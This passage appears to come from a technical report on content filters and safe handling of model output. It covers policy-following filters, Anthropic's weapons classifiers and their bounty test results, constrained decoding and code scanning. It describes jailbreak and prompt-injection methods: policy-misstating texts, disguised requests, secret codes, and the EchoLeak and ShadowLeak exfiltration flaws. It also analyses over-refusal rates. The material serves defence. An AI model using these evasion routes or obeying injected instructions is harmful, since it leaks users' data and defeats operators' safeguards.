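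The evidence is mixed on whether filters do better when they reason before answering. Qwen3.5-35B, a general model, improved its pair score from 19 to 30 when it reasoned first, although its average time rose from about 0.1 to 13 seconds. Slow mode improved SingGuard by about two percentage points, but Song and colleagues found that their filter did considerably worse when they trained it to reason first. I would test a trained filter before assuming that longer reasoning makes it follow policies better.

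### Differences between domains

The same category can also mean different things in different kinds of work. On social media, a privacy violation might be posting somebody's home address, but a personnel department handles home addresses every day and has different duties regarding them. Kang and colleagues therefore collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write examples that break each rule, along with similar examples that don't. They tested 19 filters on these examples. The table gives the F1 scores of five of them, again out of 100.

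| Filter | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 84 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71 | 68 | 90 | 64 | 85 |
| WildGuard | 76 | 57 | 87 | 55 | 80 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 77 | 51 | 86 | 49 | 84 |

Roughly half the examples are unsafe, so blocking everything would again score about 67, and many of these scores are lower. Most of the filters missed violations more often than they flagged harmless text. On social media, all 19 filters together averaged 70 percent precision and 48 percent recall.

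A filter with a very low score may still do its own job well, since one trained to catch hate speech and violence isn't trained to flag a plan for insider trading. But the results do show that developers can't assume a filter with a good general score will enforce the rules of a bank or a law firm. Kang and colleagues took most of their policies from Western institutions and global platforms, so the differences between countries may be larger than their results show.

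### Texts that misstate the rules

A filter that accepts new rules at run time can be vulnerable to false ones, because it receives the policy and the text together, and the text may contain a claim that the policy has changed. Kang and colleagues included such attacks, along with texts that distracted the filter with another task or gave it direct instructions. They then refined the attacks automatically using the filters' responses.

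The attacks on five of the strongest filters started with harmful examples that all five had caught. After the attacks, WildGuard missed 20 percent of these examples, LLM Guard 65 percent and the larger Granite Guardian 93 percent. These filters weren't built to accept arbitrary policies, so the figures don't show how well SingGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard would resist the same attacks.

OpenAI's own tests give some reason for concern that users could manipulate these filters. In one test, the user tried to make the model say a phrase that a higher-ranking instruction had forbidden. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the model OpenAI built it from. The smaller one resisted in 51 percent, compared with 64 percent for its original. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend these models, and the test measured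 obedience in general, not changes in verdicts. But a developer who relies on such a filter against determined users should test whether the text under review can override the policy.

### What a written policy leaves open

People who follow a written policy also make mistakes or interpret it differently. In the image test, human reviewers matched the reference verdicts in 89 percent of cases. Some of the disagreements may reflect errors in the references, since a separate audit found about 5 percent of the cases unsatisfactory. The policies in that test were unusually exact, listing what to block and what to allow.

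Many real rules are vaguer. For example, one policy that Piao and colleagues used to test image filters forbids content that is "counterproductive to social morale and spiritual well-being". Applying that rule requires deciding what harms morale, which is not much easier than deciding what is harmful. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts.

Written reasoning helps operators find such problems because they can see which clause led to a verdict and revise that clause. But it isn't a dependable record, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. Before explaining a blocked message to its author, an operator should therefore check the cited rule against the message.

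Narrower rules leave less to interpret. Song and colleagues broke each policy down into yes-or-no facts, so nobody has to decide whether a picture is "too violent" for a school. But one of those facts is whether an everyday tool is being used as a weapon, so a model still has to determine from the picture whether a man holding a kitchen knife is threatening someone or cooking.

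## Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related requests

A developer can also use a written policy earlier in the process, to produce training examples for a classifier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains classifiers this way to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers are the strongest case so far for content judgement, because they block very little ordinary traffic and paid attackers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them.

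### From a constitution to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the classifiers. Their policy, called a *constitution*, lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The published constitution covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with obtaining, making or deploying any "Schedule 1" chemical, and with evading controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals. The schedules come from an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Anthropic didn't have to decide which substances to include.

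The list of permitted content is much longer. It includes school chemistry, medicines and cleaning products, but also plainly harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID. The classifier learns to pass these harmful requests and leaves them to other safeguards.

Anthropic generates examples from the constitution using a model trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. The model writes queries for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes any refusals. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless queries from contractors. When the constitution changes, Anthropic can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without asking raters to review the old examples again.

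Adding examples from the permitted categories improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by more than 40 percent, probably because a classifier that can recognise harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking it.

Anthropic also trains the prompt classifier to block any attempt to set up a secret code with the model, whatever the code is for. This partly answers the 2023 argument that a filter can't judge an encrypted text if only the recipient has the key, because the classifier doesn't need the key if it can recognise the request for a code. However, the rule also blocks harmless requests, such as those from people who like puzzles.

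### Scoring a reply as it streams

The output classifier gives a new score after every token, and the program stops the reply when the score passes the threshold. Chat products display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waited for the finished text would either delay the display or act after users had already seen the text.

The difficulty is that each training label describes a whole reply, while the classifier has only the beginning. Sharma and colleagues trained it to predict from every partial reply whether the full one would be harmful. Over the course of training they moved towards using the highest probability so far,

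$$p_t = \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $z_s$ is the raw score after token $s$ and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The maximum fits the way the filter works, since a program that has stopped a reply can't take that back when later words look innocent.

Some harmful text still gets out before the output classifier stops a reply. In 10,000 automated attacks, the system blocked 96.7 percent of the full replies. When the researchers cut the replies at the point where the classifier would have stopped them, a grader model judged that 117, or 1.17 percent of all attempts, already contained harmful information. In a separate test, a software bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

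### The first version's costs and results

Anthropic first tested a prototype with human attackers. It invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively participated. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a domain. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it too impractical to deploy.

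The better-known figures are for a later, more lenient system that covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, and it used 23.7 percent more compute than the model alone. The thousands of hours of human attacks were made against the earlier system, not the one with this low refusal rate.

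A public demonstration in February 2025 partly closed that gap. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on the demonstration in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic reasonably points out that participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory, and that the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

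The average refusal rate also obscures that the classifiers are much more likely to wrongly block a working chemist than a user with an unrelated request. In a test of 1,000 ordinary conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4 percent beyond those the model itself refused. They wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in one standard exam collection and 26 percent in a harder one written for specialists.

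### Scoring the reply together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses of the first version, which used one classifier that received only the prompt and another that received only the reply. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material so that the prompt looked innocent, or they could have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only to someone who knew the prompt.

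These attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly when asked plainly, but only 32 and 49 percent under two attacks of this kind. The 2023 transformation theorem assumes a model that applies any disguise perfectly, but in 2026 a disguise still made answers much worse. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, though, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

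Anthropic's remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which first scores the prompt alone and then scores the prompt together with the reply as it is generated. If the user has set up innocent names for dangerous materials, the classifier's input includes both those definitions and the text that uses them. The researchers found that their existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. Because it was larger than the old output classifier, compute rose by 50 percent.

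### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, Anthropic used a *cascade*, in which a small classifier passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one, much as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anybody, so the first threshold can be very strict.

The saving is easy to work out. Let the large classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The small one cost about a third of that and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, so the average cost was

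$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43.$$

The first stage accounts for 77 percent of this total, so the next saving had to come from there.

The second stage still can't catch an attack that the first stage doesn't escalate. If the first stage escalates 98 percent of attacks and the second recognises 95 percent of those, the cascade catches about 93 percent of all attacks.

### A probe on the model's own activations

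In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe* on the guarded model's activations, which the model has to compute anyway to write its reply. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are what the probe learns. For one openly available model of 27 billion parameters, this would take about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

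The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. It uses almost no compute, so average compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

A raw score at each token is too jumpy to act on, because a single odd word can produce a spike. In training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

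Anthropic averages the scores of $M = 16$ tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −4, the average is −3.25, so the single high score has little effect. In live use, Anthropic replaces this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the program then has to store only one number.

They also changed how the probe learns from its mistakes. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one goes on to give weapons instructions. The first paragraph has the label "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training pushes its score towards 50 percent, although the paragraph is harmless both times. The researchers' solution is to give each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

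$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \, \ell\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

Here $y$ is the label of the whole exchange, and $\ell$ is the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly high scores dominate, and the researchers set it to 1.

For a reply with three positions and smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so almost all of the loss comes from the third position. If the reply is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.06. A plain average would give 2.7, because it would penalize the probe for correctly passing the harmless opening. If the reply is harmless, the weighted loss is about 3.0 and the plain average is 1.0. The weighting therefore penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily in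 this example, which suits a filter that ends the whole reply after one alarm.

For exchanges that the probe escalates, the final score combines both stages:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25. At a threshold of zero, the exchange would pass, so the second stage can correct a false alarm.

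Combining the two works because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe alone did nearly as well as the larger separate classifier, and the pair did better than either. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which is a good reason not to let it block anything on its own.

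Anthropic argues that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, and the probe isn't the kind of outside filter that the theorem of Ball and colleagues covers. But the attackers in these tests could only send prompts and read replies, so the tests don't show how a probe would perform on a model whose weights anybody can download.

### Comparing the four systems

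Cunningham and colleagues tested each system with paid attackers and counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*. An attack counts as one if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. They report rates from 0.0187 per thousand queries for the oldest system down to 0.0051 for the newest. The table converts these rates to failures per million queries and adds intervals that the paper doesn't give.

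| System | Relative compute | Refusal rate | Serious failures | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

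The intervals assume that failures turn up independently at a constant average rate, in which case their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is $\mu$, the chance of finding exactly $k$ is $e^{-\mu}\mu^k/k!$. For the newest system, with one failure, the upper end of the interval is the $\mu$ at which one failure or none would have had only a 2.5 percent chance:

$$e^{-\mu}(1 + \mu) = 0.025, \qquad \mu \approx 5.57.$$

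Dividing by 198,000 gives 28 per million, which is worse than the rate observed for the oldest system.

All four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest systems had the same true failure rate, the newest would still do at least this much better about 15 percent of the time. The three newer systems all score the reply together with its prompt, so they can be pooled, which gives stronger evidence. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4 or 5 percent of the time. Scoring the whole exchange therefore probably helps, but the data can't rank the three newer systems. Even these figures may overstate the evidence, because one skilled attacker can send thousands of related queries.

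The tests differed in their models and rules as well as their filters. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the middle two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues think the model matters little, because the earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, showed attackers sample questions with their grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some of these changes help attackers, and others give them less reason to report a partial success, so it is hard to tell which way they bias the comparison.

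The researchers also mention that the newest system's single failure took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of the four systems. But that minimum comes from only one failure, and the shortest of 13 times will usually be short.

No attacker in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Experts outside the programme got past the two-stage version with substantial effort and automated tools.

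The saving in compute is the clearest result. The newest system needs less than a twentieth of the oldest one's compute, and Anthropic says it adds about 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than the 87 percent fall Anthropic reports, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, because 0.38 is the 2025 figure. The researchers' rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

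### How many blocks are right

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500 blocks in a million queries. Nobody has published how many real attempts to get weapons instructions a million queries contain, but suppose there are ten and the filter catches nine. Then

$$\frac{9}{500} = 1.8\%$$

of the blocks are right, and the other 491 hit people who asked for nothing forbidden. The filter wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless query in 2,000 and is still wrong in more than 98 percent of its blocks. At the 0.38 percent of the 2025 study, it would be right about once in 400 blocks.

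Even if the filter caught all ten attacks, only 2 percent of its blocks would be correct. If attacks were a hundred times as common, the same filter would catch 900 of 1,000, and about 65 percent of its blocks would be correct.

A single block is therefore very weak evidence against a user. Repeated blocks are stronger evidence, and Anthropic says it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. But some harmless users are much more likely than others to be blocked repeatedly. Sharma and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3.4 percent on chemistry conversations, so a chemistry student would expect three or four blocks in 100 conversations. If false positives occurred at random, someone who sent 100 harmless queries would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more blocks.

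The filter wrongly blocks about 55 harmless queries for every attack it stops. Hardly anyone would object to this ratio if the nine people the filter stopped could really have made a weapon with the answers, but it would be unreasonable for a filter against rude jokes.

### What Anthropic deploys in late 2026

Anthropic has since extended these safeguards to more capable models and a wider range of subjects, and false positives have become much more noticeable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic announced that Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately strict, would sometimes catch harmless requests, and acted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the safeguards also covered cybersecurity. Still, if each query had a 0.05 percent chance of being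 blocked, a session of 20 queries would have only about a 1 percent chance of containing a block.

Anthropic made these blocks less disruptive for users by having an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the blocked queries. A user whose harmless question is blocked gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none.

In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards blocked a lot of ordinary biology.

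Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, explains why the model has biological safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, a level it calls CB-1. Anthropic does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, which would be CB-2. Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, and so does Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September. Anthropic gave the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5.

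The two-stage design is also used for requests unrelated to weapons. NeuralTrust, which sells security tools for AI systems, describes Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards as a probe on all traffic followed by a trained classifier.

The newest release, Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable is open to all users because of its biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for the same model with looser safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell by about a further 40 percent from Fable 5.1 in early testing. The classifiers still block most biology research tasks and hand them to Opus 5. Anthropic claims that the safeguards are as robust as before.

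It also takes judgement to decide how dangerous a model is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the new model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what test result would have changed its mind.

### Why judgement works here

Part of the explanation is that the classifier's task is much narrower than judging whether a text is harmful. The chemical-weapons constitution lists substances from a treaty and kinds of help with them, and a chemist could apply it to most texts without relying on their own moral views. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from a model with general harmlessness training did worse than those built from a base model without that training. Their explanation is that a model trained this way may already treat, for example, all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution makes finer distinctions.

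People also largely agree that nobody should get help with making nerve agents. This is an assumption, because the rater studies didn't measure agreement on weapons instructions, but it is much safer than assuming people agree about a joke. Anthropic can also measure success, because a question about producing a chemical has a correct answer. A grader can compare what the attacker obtained with what an unguarded model would have given. There is no correct answer to compare with a reply that demeans an ethnic group, and the people checking the filter would disagree in the same way as those who labelled its training data.

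Even for weapons, the grading had trouble distinguishing general knowledge from information somebody could act on, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The most successful attackers on the prototype often rephrased a question so harmlessly, or obtained such long answers, that the grader gave them credit for general knowledge.

Weapons have another feature that favours a leaky filter, which is that making one takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model in which each step succeeds 95 percent of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50 percent with a half-detailed one. They assume that the filter lets an attacker have the detailed answer for 60 percent of steps and the poorer one for the rest. The average chance per step is then

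$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

For a ten-step process, the attacker's chance of success falls from $0.95^{10}$, about 60 percent, to $0.77^{10}$, about 7 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake, so the real protection is probably smaller. But it shows why a filter can be useful even if it fails on many individual questions. A racist reply, however, does its harm in one step, so a filter that lets through 60 percent of such replies prevents only 40 percent of the harm.

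The method would work with any constitution. A company could write one about stereotypes, generate thousands of examples in a day and train a fast classifier that applies the rules consistently. But no treaty defines which jokes are unacceptable, so the company would have to write that list itself, and wherever the list had gaps, the examples would depend on the generating model's judgement of what is offensive.

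Biology falls between these cases. Nearly everyone wants to block instructions for spreading a dangerous virus, but vaccine research uses the same laboratory methods. A written rule can't separate the two by naming substances, because the difference often lies in who is asking and what they intend.

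## Treating model output as untrusted data

The intentions behind a request matter much less when a program receives the model's output. A browser will run hostile code whether it came from a user, an attacker or the model's own mistake. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, uses the term *improper output handling* for passing model output to another program without adequate checks. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and trust nothing it sends. Prompts can influence the output, so anyone whose text reaches the model gains indirect access to whatever receives its answers. With the mail assistant, that includes anyone who can email the employee.

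OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, in which people trust wrong answers. An employee who believes a wrong delivery date in a summary is relying too much on the model. If the summary contains code and the mail window runs it, the developer has handled the output improperly.

### A check for each recipient

Developers learned this lesson first with databases. Suppose the employee asks for all orders from a supplier called O'Brien Metals. The assistant extracts the name, and a program pastes it into a query:

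```sql
SELECT total FROM orders WHERE supplier = 'O'Brien Metals'
```

The database takes the apostrophe after the O as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command. This query merely fails, but someone who chooses the "name" carefully can add another command, which is called SQL injection. A *parameterised query* prevents this. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, `supplier = ?`, and the program sends the name separately. The database has already worked out the structure of the command, so it can only treat the name as a value, whatever characters it contains.

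Narisetty and colleagues point out that SQL injection was solved by fixing the structure of queries, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious ones. They add that this method doesn't work for text going into a model, because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. SQL does have such a grammar, so the method works for text going from the model to a database. Even if a developer can't stop a hidden instruction from influencing the model, they can still prevent the database from running the model's answer as a command.

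Placeholders help only if the developer writes the command and the model supplies the values. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the model writes whole queries, and a user asks for one that deletes every table. That query is well formed. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running model-written queries directly and recommends strict query builders, in which ordinary code assembles the command from a limited set of parts. A database account that can only read data would also stop the deletion.

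The usual check for output sent to a browser is *escaping*. Web pages use `<` to begin an instruction, such as one to run a script. Before displaying the assistant's summary, the program replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser shows as a "less than" sign. Escaping for a web page does nothing about the apostrophe in O'Brien, so OWASP recommends encoding output for the place where a program will use it.

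A shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, is more dangerous because its purpose is to run commands. OWASP lists passing model output directly to a shell as a common failure. The developer can instead keep an *allowlist*, a list of permitted values, with entries such as "list files" and "show disk space". The model picks an entry, and ordinary code runs the corresponding command. Any file name the model supplies needs its own check, since it can contain parts that point outside the permitted folder. The program should work out the file's full location, then check that it is inside that folder.

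Models often pass web addresses to other services. If a company's server fetches any address the model gives it, an outsider might use the model to reach internal systems that only the server can contact. An allowlist reduces this risk by restricting which destinations the server can reach.

None of these checks prevents the injection itself. As course notes from Loyola Marymount University explain, escaping the output comes too late to stop an attacker from manipulating the model. It only limits what the manipulated output can do next.

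### Links that carry data out

When a hidden instruction in a newsletter gets the assistant to put private data into an image address, the company can stop the leak by letting the mail window load images only from the company's own image server. Before each request, a program extracts the server name from the address and compares it with the name of that server. The program doesn't use the rest of the address or the newsletter's text, so an attacker can't get past the check by encoding the data, splitting it into pieces or wording the instruction cleverly. The program has to compare the complete server name, because an attacker can register a longer name that contains the company's.

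Such a rule can still fail in practice, as a flaw called EchoLeak showed. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, send internal data to an outsider without anyone clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and that Aim published the research on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks that had used the flaw against customers.

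Copilot already had three defences. A classifier checked incoming text for planted instructions, but this email was worded like an ordinary business request to a person. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved servers, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, so it could pass the data on to the attacker.

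The first failure is typical of content judgement, but the other two involved structured checks. The link filter checked for fewer patterns than the browser accepted. A developer can avoid this kind of gap by building the display only from permitted parts, such as plain text and links to approved servers, instead of searching finished text for bad parts. Microsoft's destination rule worked as written, since the browser contacted an approved server. But the company wanted to control where the data ended up, and the rule controlled only which server received it first. An allowlist should therefore leave out any service that forwards requests to addresses the sender chooses.

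The official record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, now classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise output that another component uses, which is essentially OWASP's category. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both assumed a serious loss of confidentiality with no action by the user, but they differed on whether the damage extends beyond the vulnerable component and whether an attacker could also alter data.

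A rule in the browser covers only requests that the browser makes. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A crafted email could make the agent visit an attacker's web address with data from the user's inbox attached. The request came from the service's own servers, so it would never have passed through a check in the user's browser.

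### Masking the tokens that would break a format

The checks so far apply to finished output. Developers can also use *grammar-constrained generation* (or constrained decoding) to make badly formed output impossible while the model is writing.

The format is usually JSON, which stores data as named fields. A *schema* specifies which fields an output must have and which values they may take. Suppose the mail assistant has to sort incoming mail, and its answer must have a type ("invoice", "delivery" or "other") and say whether the mail is urgent (true or false). A valid answer is:

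```json
{"type": "invoice", "urgent": true}
```

A model writes one token at a time. For each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ordinarily the program then draws a token from this distribution or takes the most probable one. With constrained generation, it first does the following:

1. It works out from the text so far which tokens could come next in a valid answer.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is the *mask*.
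3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for this. If $P(s)$ is the model's probability for token $s$ after the text so far and $V$ is the set of tokens the schema allows there, the new probability is

$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z} \text{ if } s \in V, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}, \qquad Z = \sum_{s' \in V} P(s').$$

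Suppose the assistant has written everything up to `"urgent": ` and the model would like to continue with "yes".

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| true | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| false | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

Here $Z$ is 0.4, so 0.30 becomes 0.75. After "true", the program allows only the closing bracket, which completes the answer. The schema allows only six answers. An instruction hidden in an email could still make the assistant choose the wrong one, but it can't make the assistant add a web address or a command.

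*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much freedom the mask leaves by summing $\log_2$ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Fixed text contributes nothing, but a free-text field contributes nearly as much per token as unrestricted writing, which is almost 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A choice among six answers contributes at most about 2.6 bits in total, so adding one free-text "comment" field can undo most of the restriction.

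A completed answer is guaranteed to fit the grammar only if the software computes the masks correctly, which isn't a safe assumption. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which presents another tool, reports that competing tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six systems on 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in what they supported. The length limit can also cut an answer off before its closing bracket. The program that receives the answer should therefore validate it again, which takes little time.

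### What the mask costs

Computing a mask naively is slow because the program has to test the whole vocabulary at every step. *XGrammar-2* (2026) explains that its predecessor avoided most of this work by sorting tokens in advance into those that are always allowed at a given point in the grammar, those that never are, and those that depend on the earlier text. Only the last group needs testing while the model writes. In *XGrammar* (2024), this reduced the time to compute the mask to under 40 microseconds per token for JSON. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 10,000 microseconds for each, so the mask would add less than half a percent to the generation time.

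Token masks take more work to compute for programming languages than for JSON schemas, because programming-language grammars are harder to check. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports computing masks for complex programming languages 300 to 700 times faster than the best earlier tool, so the extra work may soon matter less.

The effect on accuracy is more controversial. Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the right answer fits the format. Masking divides the probability of each remaining token by $Z$, which is at most 1, so that probability can't fall. If "true" is correct in the example, its probability rises from 30 to 75 percent.

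The tests covered models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters. With the same prompt and reasoning, masking raised accuracy for all six models compared. Accuracy rose from 60.7 to 66.1 percent for the smallest model and from 86.8 to 89.9 percent for the largest.

Earlier studies found that strict formats made models less accurate, but researchers disagree about why. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss to differences in prompts and output formats. Verma (2026) blames the constraint itself in "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models*. Part of the explanation may be how much of the reply the grammar covers. The proof keeps the reasoning fixed, but if the model also has to reason inside a JSON field,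 the mask can change that reasoning.

The effect of constraints varies widely between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), they raised one weak model's accuracy from 0 to 75 percent but lowered a 405-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5 to 35 percent. Developers should therefore measure the effect on the model they plan to use. They should also consider letting the model reason in free text and applying the mask only to the final answer, which added fewer than 15 tokens in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

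### Generated code

Many companies use models to write software, and this output goes to a compiler or interpreter, which will run almost anything. Escaping the output doesn't help, because the company wants the code to run. A grammar can guarantee that the code is well formed, but insecure code is usually well formed too.

Companies therefore use scanners, which search code for known insecure patterns without running it. One is CodeShield, part of Meta's open-source collection of filters for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that copies a popular but insecure way of building a database query by joining pieces of text, as in the O'Brien Metals case. CodeShield flags the pattern, and the agent has to revise its code, for instance by using a parameterised query, until the scan is clean.

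CodeShield works in two stages. The first settles about 90 percent of cases in about 60 milliseconds, and the second scans the rest more thoroughly in about 300 milliseconds. In a test on hand-labelled code, CodeShield had a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 79 percent. At those rates, if 300 of 1,000 pieces of code were insecure, it would catch 237, miss 63 and wrongly flag about 10 secure pieces.

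That is a good result, but the evidence for it is old and fairly limited. The same two figures appear in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), where Meta's researchers labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per programming language, all from their own test cases. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) repeats the figures and warns that the tool "is not a panacea". The figures probably describe code from 2023 models and may not hold for the flaws that current models produce.

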